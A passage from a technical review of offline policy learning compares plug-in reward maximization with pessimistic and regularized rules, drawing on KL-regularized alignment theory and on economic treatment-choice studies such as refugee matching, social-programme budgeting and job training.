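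| 0.05 | 37% | 0.038 | 0.126 |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.100 | 0.001 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty removes nearly nine tenths of the regret that the overestimate would cause, because B starts with a probability of only 1% and its odds against A rise only about sevenfold. If B really is better, the penalty also gives up most of the benefit, as a lower confidence bound would. But unlike the bound, the penalty doesn't depend on the number of rows, so it holds B back just as much after a million rows as after a thousand.

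Wu and colleagues measure regret on the penalized objective $J$, with the true reward $r$ in place of the fitted one. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the best policy for that objective and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the fitted reward produces. The identity behind the closed formula gives

$$J(\pi_\beta)-J(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big]\;\le\;\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi'(a\mid x)\,\big(\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

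where $\pi'$ is the regularized policy for some reward between $r$ and $\hat r$. A KL divergence has its minimum where the two policies agree, so small errors in the reward affect it only at second order.

For example, take two responses that the reference model writes equally often, with true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and let $\beta=0.1$. If the fitted lead is zero instead of 0.2, the penalized regret is 0.043. If the fitted lead is 0.1, the regret is 0.008, and at 0.15 it is 0.002. Each halving of the error cuts the regret to about a fifth. Without a penalty, the regret stays at zero until the fitted reward underestimates the lead by more than 0.2, and then it jumps to 0.2.

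When the family of reward models contains the true reward, the mean squared error of the fit and the penalized regret both fall in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons. Without regularization, the usual worst-case number is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

However, penalized regret leaves out the reward lost to the penalty itself, which more data can't eliminate. In the two-response example, the regularized policy picks the better response only 88% of the time even with a perfect reward model, so its average reward is 0.576 instead of 0.6.

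### The price of the guarantee

The squared error in the bound is an average over responses from $\pi'$, but the log usually contains responses from the reference model. Wu and colleagues convert one average into the other using the earlier limit on how far the probabilities can differ, which is a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ in either direction for rewards between 0 and 1. A log that covers the reference model's responses therefore covers every candidate policy to some extent. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, the regret is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

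$$n\;\ge\;\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\cdot\frac{C\,\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $C$ is 1 if the log covers the reference model's responses perfectly and larger otherwise. The factor in front is about 120 at $\beta=1$, 1.8 million at $\beta=0.2$ and 79 billion at $\beta=0.1$. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth is real or an artifact of their proof. Either way, the theorem can't explain good results at $\beta=0.1$ with realistic amounts of data.

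The simulations don't test the guarantee for recorded data, because the learner collected new comparisons as it went. They compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods, not pessimistic ones, using six actions and $\beta=1$. Greedy sampling learned at nearly the same rate, with slightly higher total regret.

Pessimism can avoid the exponential factor. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, study a penalty with the two policies swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. They subtract a margin from each fitted reward before optimizing. For a finite table of contexts and actions, the number of rows they need is, up to logarithms, proportional to

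$$\frac{\rho^2\,|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|}{\beta\,\varepsilon},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ count the contexts and actions, and $\rho$ is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. Only the optimal policy has to be well covered, while the greedy guarantee needs the log to cover all candidates.

The ratio $\rho$ can still be large. If B really is worth 0.8 in the ten-action example, the optimal policy under this penalty at $\beta=0.1$ takes B 52% of the time instead of 1%, so $\rho^2$ is about 2,750. That is far less than $e^{2/\beta}\approx485$ million, though the comparison is rough because the two penalties define different objectives.

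Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for problems with two actions, no method can guarantee a regret below the order of the smaller of $1/(\beta n)$ and $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 rows, these are equal at $\beta=0.01$, and with a much weaker penalty the limit is the usual slow rate, $1/\sqrt n$. Their results, like those for greedy sampling, assume that the family of reward models contains the true reward.

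### When the best response has a clear lead

A fitted reward can rank the right response first long before it gives every response the right probability. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, therefore measures only the value lost by returning the response with the highest fitted reward. Kang calls this temperature-zero regret, because a language model sampled at temperature zero always picks its most probable option. This is the ordinary regret of the plug-in rule without a penalty, restricted to responses that the reference model can produce.

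If the best response always leads by a fixed margin, this regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Suppose we compare two responses repeatedly and choose the one that wins more often. If the better one leads by 1 unit of reward, it wins 73% of comparisons, and about six more comparisons halve the chance of a wrong choice. If it leads by only 0.1, it wins 52.5%, and halving that chance takes about 555 more comparisons.

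Kang's theorem extends this to a whole family of reward models. A reward that ranks the wrong response first must predict the comparisons worse than the true reward does, by at least some amount $\gamma$ in average loss. The chance that random noise hides a fixed difference falls exponentially, so the expected regret is at most a constant times $e^{-cn}$, with

$$c=\frac{\gamma^2}{128\,(\log 2+2B)^2}$$

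for pairwise comparisons and rewards between $-B$ and $B$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $B=1$, the bound shrinks by a factor of $e$ for every 93,000 comparisons. It describes the shape of the curve better than the amount of data needed.

The margin assumption is very strong, because it must hold for every reward in the fitted family, not just the true one. In an ordinary linear or neural family, gradually changing the parameters can turn a reward that ranks response A first into one that ranks response B first. Somewhere along the way, two responses must tie for first place, which the assumption forbids. For such a family, the assumption can hold only if all the rewards already agree on the best response, in which case choosing it requires no feedback.

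A weaker version of the argument avoids this problem. If the best response leads by $\Delta$ under the true reward, any fitted reward whose errors are all below $\Delta/2$ still ranks that response first. Under Kang's other assumptions, the chance of a larger error also falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. But the rate then depends on the unknown true reward, so nobody can say in advance how many comparisons are enough.

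The speed also depends on how often the log contains the relevant responses. If the reference model produces a response once in a million times, it appears in only about two comparisons per million. Mistakes about that response barely affect the average loss, which makes $\gamma$ tiny and $c$ even smaller. This is why the plug-in rule can fail in the construction by Li and colleagues, even though the best action leads by 0.49. Their construction adds ever rarer actions as the log grows, so the exponential decline never begins.

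Kang's simulation was favourable to the plug-in rule. It used six actions, a reference policy that chose among them uniformly, and a reward family that contained the true reward. Kang rejected 46 randomly generated problems before finding one where the best action led the second best by at least 0.2 in all 20,000 contexts. In that problem the smallest lead was 0.27 and the average was 1.9. Between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation in the logarithm of regret, while a $1/n$ curve explained 65.6%. But the exponential fit put regret at only about 0.0001 with 100 comparisons, so the problem was already easy at that sample size.

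Many prompts have no single best response, since changing a word or two may make no difference. The uniform margin condition then fails, but choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses loses almost no reward. Near-ties make it slower to identify the best response, but they harm the policy less.

### Decisions between two treatments

Economists have an older argument for the plug-in rule. For an agency deciding whether to offer a treatment to a group of people, the rule is to offer it if the estimated gain is above zero, however uncertain the estimate. In 2009, Hirano and Porter proved that in large samples this rule has the smallest possible worst-case regret, if wrongly treating people is counted as equally bad as wrongly leaving them untreated.

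Their analysis concentrates on cases where the true gain is so close to zero that even a long log leaves the choice uncertain, which *Producing Policy Recommendations* calls knife-edge cases. In these cases, a smooth statistical model behaves like a much simpler problem in which the agency must decide from one normally distributed estimate. Raising the cutoff above zero prevents some harmful treatments but makes the agency miss more of the useful ones.

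In that simple problem, a cutoff of zero has a worst-case regret of 0.17 standard errors. Requiring the estimate to be at least 1.64 standard errors above zero, as in a usual significance test, raises the worst-case regret to 0.84 standard errors. Requiring a positive lower confidence bound is the same rule, so pessimism about the gain from a new treatment increases worst-case regret here. The main argument for pessimism doesn't apply, because the agency has only one estimated difference and never compares a precise estimate with many noisy ones.

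The result also covers average regret under a prior belief. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) uses both versions to justify a plug-in rule for a welfare measure that accounts for inequality. The measure has to change smoothly with the estimated quantities.

*Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) proves that, without that smoothness, averaging over the uncertainty in the estimates can beat the plug-in rule. In its setting, even unlimited data would only narrow the gain to a range. Suppose an analyst has two valid lower limits on the gain and uses the higher one. If both estimates are $-0.01$ with independent standard errors of 0.05, the plug-in rule rejects the treatment. But averaging the higher limit over the uncertainty gives about $-0.01+0.56\times0.05=0.018$, which favours treatment. The two rules also disagreed in the paper's application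 to male youths, where the optimal rule was to treat. *Optimal treatment assignment rules under capacity constraints* (2025) finds that the plug-in rule can also stop being optimal for programmes with limited places if the welfare function has kinks.

The best policy also depends on how the decision maker weighs losses. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) squares regret before averaging it, so large losses count for more. The best rule then treats people with a probability that rises as a logistic function of the estimated gain divided by its standard error. When the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses, the KL-regularized policy also chooses between them with a logistic probability, but it divides the difference in fitted reward by $\beta$ instead of by its standard error.

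### Why errors in the reward often cost little

An error in a fitted reward costs something only where it reverses the true lead, and the loss then equals that lead. Suppose the lead varies evenly between 0 and 1 across contexts, and the fitted lead is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The regret is then at most

$$\int_0^\varepsilon t\,dt=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

With an error of 0.1, the regret is at most 0.005, because only a tenth of contexts could get the wrong action and the average loss in those contexts is at most 0.05. In the worst case, every context would have a lead just below 0.1, and the regret could reach 0.1.

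In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao prove that the plug-in rule's regret shrinks significantly faster than that of methods that fit the model directly for the quality of its decisions, because a given problem doesn't have arbitrarily many near-ties. Worst-case bounds allow the problem to become harder as the log grows, so that the gap between the best action and the next best is always small enough to cause mistakes. The fast rates require the error in the fitted reward to keep shrinking, which doesn't happen if the model family can't represent the true differences between actions.

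### Biased estimates that lead to better decisions

Even a model with persistent error can lead to good decisions. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that an estimate only needs to fall on the correct side of the decision threshold. Suppose a training course raises a job seeker's chance of finding work by 5 percentage points, and the course is worth its cost if the gain exceeds 3 points. An agency could estimate the gain using a small experiment, or using a large log in which the people who took the course differ from the others in unrecorded ways.

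| Source of the estimate | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 0 | 4 | 4.0 | 31% |
| Large log, slight underestimate | −1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2% |
| Large log, larger underestimate | −3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 98% |
| Large log, overestimate | +5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | Below 0.1% |

The estimate in the last row has the largest total error but almost always leads to the right decision. But the same bias would also lead the agency to enrol people for whom the course isn't worthwhile. Fernández-Loría and Provost expect bias to help when it is largest for the people who benefit most, for instance if advertisers target likely buyers and the ads also affect those buyers most. The agency can't use the biased log alone to check whether its own bias follows this pattern.

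A test with real data used an advertising experiment with almost 14 million users, 85% of whom saw the advertisement. One decision tree estimated how much the advertisement raised each user's chance of buying. Another, trained only on the 15% who didn't see the advertisement, predicted who would buy without it. On held-out users, the second tree was better at finding the people the advertisement affected most, although the first had over six times as much training data. People who were likely to buy anyway also responded more strongly to the advertisement, and purchases were easier to predict than the advertisement's effects.

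This shortcut produces a ranking that can help allocate a fixed budget, but it doesn't show whether an advertisement is worth its cost. It can also fail when the treatment harms some people. Fernández-Loría and Provost give the example of customer retention, where modeling negative effects is important.

### The playlist experiment

The plug-in rule lost in a much larger test at the music service Spotify. In *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues (2020) used 770 million observations from an experiment that randomly assigned playlists to one of four recommender systems. The existing system received 86.68% and each of three new systems 4.44%. They aimed to choose the system that would lead each user to stream the most songs, based on the user's country, platform, subscription, time as a user and choice of playlist.

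They fitted decision trees with three goals. The first was to predict the number of streams under each system, and the second was to predict each new system's effect compared with the existing one. Both approaches then chose the system with the highest prediction, as in the plug-in rule. The third goal was to find the best assignment directly. Each row counted as a vote for the system used, weighted by the number of streams divided by the logging probability, so this approach maximized an importance-weighted estimate of policy value.

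| Goal of the fit | Squared error for streams | Squared error for effects | Increase in streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict streams | 0.057 | 46.287 | 2.88% |
| Predict effects | 0.111 | 46.276 | 2.78% |
| Choose the best system | 0.059 | 46.305 | 3.71% |

Each approach was best at its own goal. The direct search gained about 28% more than the better plug-in rule, although it predicted streams and effects slightly less well. Giving everyone the system with the best average brought no significant gain. These gains are importance-weighted estimates on held-out data. They are fairly precise because the sample is very large and no weight exceeded 23.

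The result depended on the type of model. With three features or fewer, predicting streams worked about as well as searching directly. With random forests, which have less random error than single trees, direct search had no significant advantage. The five features have only 10,944 possible combinations, with an average of about 3,100 rows per combination for each new system, so a simple table of average streams would be a useful further comparison. It would show how much the plug-in rule lost because of how the trees grouped users.

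### Very flexible policies

Direct search has a serious weakness when the policy can memorize the log. Suppose there are two actions, with rewards of exactly 0.6 and 0.5 in every context. A coin flip chose each logged action, and no context occurs twice. The policy with the highest importance-weighted value repeats every logged action, because a row adds to the estimate only if the policy takes the logged action. Its estimated value is $2\times0.55=1.1$, although no action earns more than 0.6. Its true value in those contexts is 0.55, the same as the coin flip's.

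A flexible reward model doesn't have this incentive. It fits 0.6 to one action and 0.5 to the other, and can choose correctly if it extends this pattern to the actions the log doesn't show. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020), Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable if one policy remains optimal when the logging policy redraws its actions in the same contexts. Fitting rewards by least squares has this property, but maximizing importance-weighted rewards doesn't.

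Subtracting 0.55 from every reward would fix the example, because the policy would then repeat good actions and avoid bad ones. In general, the amount to subtract must lie between the two actions' rewards in each context. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that finding this amount is as hard as learning the reward function itself.

Doubly robust scores subtract the fitted reward but keep the noise. In the job-training example, two similar participants had scores of 0.9 and −1.1 only because one found work and the other didn't. A policy flexible enough to treat each person separately would enrol the first and reject the second. The playlist trees avoided this problem because thousands of rows shared each combination of features, but a neural network trained on each prompt only once doesn't have that protection.

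### Conditions for relying on the fitted reward

The results that favour the plug-in rule share several conditions:

- The reward model can represent the true differences between actions, or its errors leave the best action in first place.
- The log has enough information about every action that the fitted reward might favour, or a penalty keeps the policy away from the rest.
- Errors in the estimated differences are small compared with the true leads, except in near-ties where a wrong choice costs little.
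- The recorded feedback ranks actions in the same order as the true reward.
- The decision maker needs a good choice, not an accurate value for it.

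## What do economists' policy choices show?

Economists often need an accurate value as well as a good choice, because an agency has to justify the cost of changing its rules. Their standard way of choosing is called empirical welfare maximization. "Welfare" here means policy value, measured for example in earnings or employment, and the rule picks the policy in a class $\Pi$ with the highest estimate:

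$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\hat V(\pi).$$

Kitagawa and Tetenov analysed this rule in 2018, using importance weighting to estimate welfare. They proved that its expected regret falls at the fastest possible worst-case rate. Athey and Wager's method applies the same rule to doubly robust scores.

These results concern how good the choice of policy is. They don't make the highest estimate a fair forecast of how well the chosen policy will perform, although published studies often report it as one.

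### How often a model judges its own policy

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* (2015 to 2024) for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to choose a decision, and presented the resulting gain as a main finding. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of 875 papers, and the researchers read the 111 that passed and found that 55 qualified.

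| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Used a fitted model to estimate the policy's value | 53 of 55 |
| Used the same fitted model that had chosen the policy | 35 of 53 |
| Defended the estimate by the model's predictive accuracy | 25 of 53 |
| Defended it by its stability across samples | 19 of 53 |
| Fitted the evaluation model to separate data | 4 of 53 |
| Reported a confidence interval for the gain | 9 of 53 |

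None of the nine intervals accounted for the search. Accuracy and stability are weak defences, since the straight line fitted to doses had both and still led to the choice of a worthless dose.

The survey counts papers that could have overstated their gains, but doesn't measure how many did. Many of them also lacked an easy alternative. None of the 53 used a randomized trial, so importance weighting would usually have required estimated logging probabilities.

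### Refugee matching

The same researchers tested the method on refugee resettlement, where the stakes are high. Resettlement agencies in the United States assign arriving refugees to cities. In 2018, Bansak and colleagues proposed predicting each refugee's chance of finding work in each city, then choosing the assignment with the highest predicted total employment. Published estimates of the gain from such matching range from 22% to 75%.

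Bastani and colleagues built a simulation with 43 locations in which matching can't help. The chance that a refugee with characteristics $x$ finds work in location $t$ is

$$\tfrac12 f_X(x)+\tfrac12 f_L(t).$$

Some refugees do better than others, and some locations are better than others, but no refugee is especially suited to any location. If location $t$ has $c_t$ places and all of them are filled, expected total employment is

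$$\tfrac12\sum_i f_X(x_i)+\tfrac12\sum_t c_t\,f_L(t),$$

which is the same whoever goes where. The simulated log had 33,000 randomly placed refugees, and the algorithm then assigned 1,000 new ones.

With boosted decision trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, the standard method produced a false gain of around 60%. It produced smaller false gains with two other types of model, though their order changed under other simulation settings. Importance weighting was right on average but too noisy to be useful.

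The random part of the winner's curse could account for much of this. At an employment rate of 34%, a 60% gain is about 20 percentage points. The largest of 43 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 2.2 standard errors above zero. Prediction errors of about nine points per location would therefore be enough to produce a gain of this size, if the limits on places didn't restrict the choice.

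Refitting the models to resampled versions of the same data reduced the false gain for boosted trees but left it large, and didn't reduce it at all for a regularized logistic regression. The simulation didn't include an evaluation model trained on entirely new refugees, so it can't show how much of the bias would remain with proper sample splitting. It also provides no evidence about regret, because every assignment in the simulation has zero regret.

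Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded to this criticism in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by re-evaluating the real assignments. Past placements had been close to random, so the researchers could calculate placement probabilities from the number of refugees sent to each location. They had also trained the prediction models on refugees who arrived earlier than those used for evaluation. The table gives gains in percentage points over an actual employment rate of about 34%, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

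| Setting | Fitted model | Doubly robust | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and models from 2018 study | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| Same, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| All 2016 arrivals, new models | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Same, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
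| Same, estimated probabilities, no pooling | 8.4 | 8.6 (3.1 to 14.0) | 8.3 (1.1 to 15.5) |

Pooling combines all locations that each received less than 1% of refugees. The algorithm assigns people to the pool, and a lottery decides where in the pool they go. This caps the weights at about 100, but it also changes the policy.

Across ten settings, the doubly robust gains ranged from 7.1 to 19.7 points and the importance-weighted gains from 1.6 to 20.7. Four of the importance-weighted intervals and two of the doubly robust ones extended below zero. The ten results share most of their data, so they aren't independent.

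Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. In seven settings the doubly robust estimate was higher than the fitted model's, the opposite of what the curse predicts. But for the original data, subtracting the doubly robust interval from the model's 13.2 points gives an overestimate of −10.4 to 17.7 points, a range that includes both zero and the full reported gain. The evidence for a real gain is stronger in the 2016 data, particularly with estimated probabilities. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the variance formula treats individuals as independently placed, although families were placed together.

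Shrinkage may explain the difference from the simulation. Boosted trees limit how far each tree can move a prediction, and the Bayesian trees used for the 2016 data pull predictions toward a prior. If the models identify which locations suit a person but understate how much they help, the assignment can be good even though the predicted gain is too small. This shrinkage builds Smith and Winkler's remedy into the model and, like that remedy, depends on a reasonable prior.

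A positive average gain also doesn't guarantee a gain for every group of arrivals. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that for some groups, matching on predicted employment would have led to fewer jobs than the agency's past policy. To address this, it proposes an algorithm that adjusts the assignments afterwards.

### Policy learning with confidence

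The refugee papers disagree about how to evaluate a policy after choosing it. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, bring the uncertainty into the choice itself. Their rule, called PoLeCe, is a form of pessimism that chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big\{\hat V(\pi)-k\,s(\pi)\big\},$$

where $s(\pi)$ is the standard error of the policy's estimated value. Setting $k=0$ gives empirical welfare maximization.

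To choose $k$, the analyst repeatedly simulates the estimation errors for all the policies on the menu, divides each error by its standard error, and records the largest ratio in each simulation. The analyst then sets $k$ to $q$, the 95th percentile of these maximums. In 95% of samples, every policy's true value is at least as large as its penalised estimate. The agency can therefore report the chosen policy's penalised estimate as a lower bound on its true value with 95% confidence, without further correction for the search. This guarantee requires approximately normal errors and estimates without substantial systematic bias.

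The regret bound depends on the penalty. Let $s_0$ be the smallest standard error among the truly best policies and $s_{\max}$ the largest on the menu. With probability of at least 90%, again for normal errors,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;s_0\,(q_0+k)+s_{\max}\,\max(0,\,q-k),$$

where $q_0$ is the 95th percentile of the largest error among the best policies alone. Without a penalty, $s_{\max}$ can make the bound large. With $k=q$, the second term disappears, as in the general guarantee for pessimism.

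### Dividing a budget among 14 programmes

Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the rule to 14 social programmes in the United States, all evaluated in randomized trials. They measure welfare by the marginal value of public funds, the benefit to recipients per dollar of net cost to the government. The budget can be split in any proportion. They treat the errors in the programmes' estimates as independent, so the standard error of an allocation with shares $\pi_j$ is $\sqrt{\sum_j\pi_j^2s_j^2}$.

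| Age group | Rule | Allocation | Estimated value | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | Highest estimate | All to employment support services | 1.39 | −2.14 |
| Over 25 | PoLeCe | 97% Medicaid for single adults, 3% job training | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 25 and under | Highest estimate | All to Head Start preschools | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| 25 and under | PoLeCe | 51% Head Start, 49% Wisconsin college grants | 1.64 | 0.76 |

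For the older group, the standard error is 1.11 for the employment services and 0.04 for Medicaid. PoLeCe's choice has an estimated value 0.22 lower, but the estimate is far more precise. The choice includes a small share for job training (estimate 1.38, standard error 0.40) for diversification. Moving the first few cents of each dollar there from Medicaid raises the estimated value and slightly lowers the standard error, because independent errors partly offset each other. This barely affects the result, since Medicaid alone has a lower bound of about 1.03.

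How much the penalty lowers the regret bound for this group depends on which programme is truly the best. With eight programmes, $q$ is about 3.2. If Medicaid is the best, the bound is $0.04\times1.64+1.11\times3.2\approx3.6$ without the penalty and $0.04\times(1.64+3.2)\approx0.19$ with it. If the employment services are the best, the bound is about 5.4 with or without the penalty. Actual regret could be much smaller than these bounds under either rule.

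Smith and Winkler's shrinkage is another way to judge the two allocations. Suppose that in each age group, true values have a prior mean equal to the average estimate and a prior standard deviation of 0.4. For the older group, the estimate for employment services shrinks from 1.39 to 0.91, job training's shrinks to 1.12 and Medicaid's stays at 1.16. Medicaid then has the highest expected value as well as the best guarantee. For the younger group, Head Start's estimate shrinks to 1.14 and the college grants' to 1.05, so giving everything to Head Start still has a higher expected value than PoLeCe's even split, though the split has a stronger guarantee.

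The calculation accounts only for sampling error. The standard errors come from the upper ends of published intervals, some of which reflect more than sampling. Estimates for early childhood programmes also depend on how researchers forecast children's lifetime earnings. An error in that forecast would affect Head Start's estimate without widening its margin of error.

### Assigning treatments in experiments

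The two rules nearly agree when all policies have similar standard errors. In a sobriety experiment in India, researchers randomly assigned cycle-rickshaw drivers to one of three payment schemes. The control group received 90 rupees for each visit to the study office. The incentive group received 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they didn't. The third group could later choose between these incentives and an unconditional payment.

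Chernozhukov and colleagues used data on 222 rickshaw drivers to choose one of three schemes for each of four types of driver, which gives $3^4=81$ possible policies. A driver's type depended on whether he owned his rickshaw and whether he had always been sober before the experiment. The outcome was the share of days worked.

| Policy | Estimated share of days worked | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
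| Highest estimate | 0.904 | 0.857 |
| PoLeCe | 0.903 | 0.858 |
| Control scheme for everyone | 0.891 | 0.841 |

The first two policies differ only for rickshaw owners who had not always been sober. Both lower bounds are below the control scheme's estimate of 0.891, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either policy to the simplest one.

The rules disagreed more in a Kenyan experiment on ways of saving for health expenses. Of the 625 possible policies, the one with the highest estimate would raise spending on preventive health products to 890 shillings per person, but its lower bound was only 100. PoLeCe chose a policy with an estimate of 587 and a lower bound of 366.

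To compare regret, the researchers treated the estimates from these experiments as the true values and simulated new errors around them. They did the same for an experiment in India that compared 74 ways of encouraging measles vaccination with a control group. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best policy's value.

| Simulation | Average regret, highest estimate | Average regret, PoLeCe | 95th percentile, highest estimate | 95th percentile, PoLeCe |
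|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles shots | 8.0% | 8.9% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| Measles shots per dollar | 1.7% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Health savings | 15.9% | 28.1% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Sobriety | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

For the number of measles shots, PoLeCe was slightly worse on average but avoided the most serious mistakes. In the savings simulation it was worse on both measures, because the best policy was also the least precisely estimated.

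That last result may understate PoLeCe's performance. The simulations treated noisy estimates as true values, so the policy with the highest estimate was the best by construction. In the real experiment, its high estimate could be largely luck. The simulations also drew an independent error for each policy. Real policies that treat most people alike share most of their errors, so a search over them has fewer chances to find a lucky estimate.

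### Job training

Targeting can fail to beat a simple rule even in a large experiment. The US National Job Training Partnership Act study randomly offered applicants training and related services and recorded their earnings over the next 30 months. *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (Ponomarev and Semenova, 2024) compares several rules using data on 9,223 applicants. Gains are in dollars per person, relative to training nobody.

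| Rule | Share trained | Estimated gain | Standard error | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | 100% | 1,290 | 348 | 718 |
| Regression on past earnings | 99% | 1,043 | 395 | 394 |
| Random forest on past earnings | 92% | 1,070 | 335 | 518 |
| Random forest on past earnings and education | 77% | 996 | 394 | 348 |

Every learned rule had a smaller estimated gain than training everyone, and the lower bound on its gain was smaller too. The differences of 220 to 293 dollars are smaller than the standard errors, so they don't prove that targeting does harm, but they give no reason to use it. Part of the last rule's disadvantage comes from sample splitting, which left only two thirds of the data for estimating its value.

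Simple rules based on education did better. Training everyone with at most 15 years of schooling, which leaves out college graduates, had an estimated gain of 1,440 dollars. When the menu contained only three education cutoffs, the lower bound on the best achievable gain was 783 dollars, higher than the bound for training everyone. With all twelve cutoffs, the bound fell to 650 dollars because the multiplier has to cover more chances of error. A refinement that ignores clearly inferior cutoffs raised it to 724 dollars. The three cutoffs have to be chosen beforehand, based on graduation years, because choosing them after seeing the results would bring back the winner's curse.

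Ponomarev and Semenova also prove that the best policy to implement and the best policy to report can differ. Suppose training raises outcomes by 0.02 for half of a population and lowers them by 0.02 for the other half. It also reduces the variance of outcomes from 10 to 1. The best policy trains only the first half and has a value of 0.50, while training everyone has a value of 0.49.

With 10,000 people, each assigned by a coin flip, the standard error is 0.033 for the best policy and 0.014 for training everyone. Their average lower bounds are therefore about 0.445 and 0.467, so the worse policy has the higher bound. An agency choosing by lower bound would usually train everyone and lose 0.01 relative to the best policy. This reversal happens only when treatment effects are close to zero. Such effects seem common in the data from the training program, where the effect was statistically insignificant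 in eleven of the twelve education groups.

The best policy is worth at least as much as any other, so a valid lower bound on one policy's gain is also a lower bound on the best achievable gain. That bound doesn't automatically apply to the policy the search picks for having the highest estimate, because that policy may be worth less.

### Correcting the estimate or changing the policy

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey address the value of the chosen policy directly in their 2024 paper *Inference on Winners*. They keep the policy with the highest estimate and ask what its estimate means, given that it won. For independent, normally distributed estimates, let $x$ be the winner's estimate, $s$ its standard error and $L$ the runner-up's estimate. Winning tells us that the winner's estimate exceeded $L$. A corrected value $v$ that is equally likely to be too high or too low then solves

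$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((x-v)/s\big)}{1-\Phi\big((L-v)/s\big)}=\frac12.$$

Among the programmes for the younger age group, this lowers Head Start's value from 1.84 to about 1.64. The whole budget still goes to Head Start, so regret doesn't change.

For the older group, the employment services beat job training by only 1.39 to 1.38. Applied to these rounded figures, the formula gives a corrected value of about −84. Such a narrow win is consistent with almost any true value, so it provides little information for the correction. The 2024 paper also develops a hybrid method that limits such extreme results.

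Corrections of this kind generally assume that each policy's estimate would be unbiased without the search. The assumption holds for average outcomes in an experiment with a few treatments, as in the simulations by Berman, Zhang and Zhao. As Bastani and colleagues point out, it usually fails when a fitted model predicts each person's outcome under each treatment.

An agency may also want a policy whose improvement it can prove. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, choose policies with the later test in mind. They plan to estimate the improvement over the logging policy by importance weighting on held-out data:

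$$\hat\tau(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_i\,(w_i-1).$$

If the new policy treats a person with the same probability as the logging policy did, the weight is 1, and that person and the noise in their outcome drop out of the sum. The method calculates a range of policies that trade off the expected improvement against the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the logging policy, particularly for people whose outcomes vary a lot.

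Suppose a coin flip decided whether each of 2,000 people, in two groups of 1,000, was treated. Treatment raises the average outcome by 1 in both groups, but the standard deviation of outcomes, $\sigma$, is 5 in the steady group and 30 in the volatile one. For simplicity, outcomes are measured from the midpoint between the treated and untreated averages. If the policy treats a share $\tfrac12+d$ of a group, that group's average outcome improves by $d$, and each person adds a variance of $4d^2\sigma^2$ to the sum.

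| Policy | Improvement | Standard error | Expected z-score | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Treat all of the steady group and 51% of the volatile group | 0.26 | 0.08 | 3.2 | 94% |

The test requires a z-score above 1.64. The cautious policy has the highest expected z-score but only about half the improvement of treating everyone, so it has more regret if the agency adopts any policy it is given. If the agency adopts only policies that pass the test and otherwise keeps the coin flip, the expected improvement is $0.27\times0.50\approx0.14$ for treating everyone and $0.94\times0.26\approx0.24$ for the cautious policy.

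The theory assumes the averages and variances of the outcomes are known, but in practice a model has to estimate them from training data. A poor model can lead to a policy that improves little or fails the test. But it doesn't make the test unreliable, because the held-out outcomes aren't used to choose the policy and the logging probabilities are known.

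## What does offline reinforcement learning show when decisions come in sequence?

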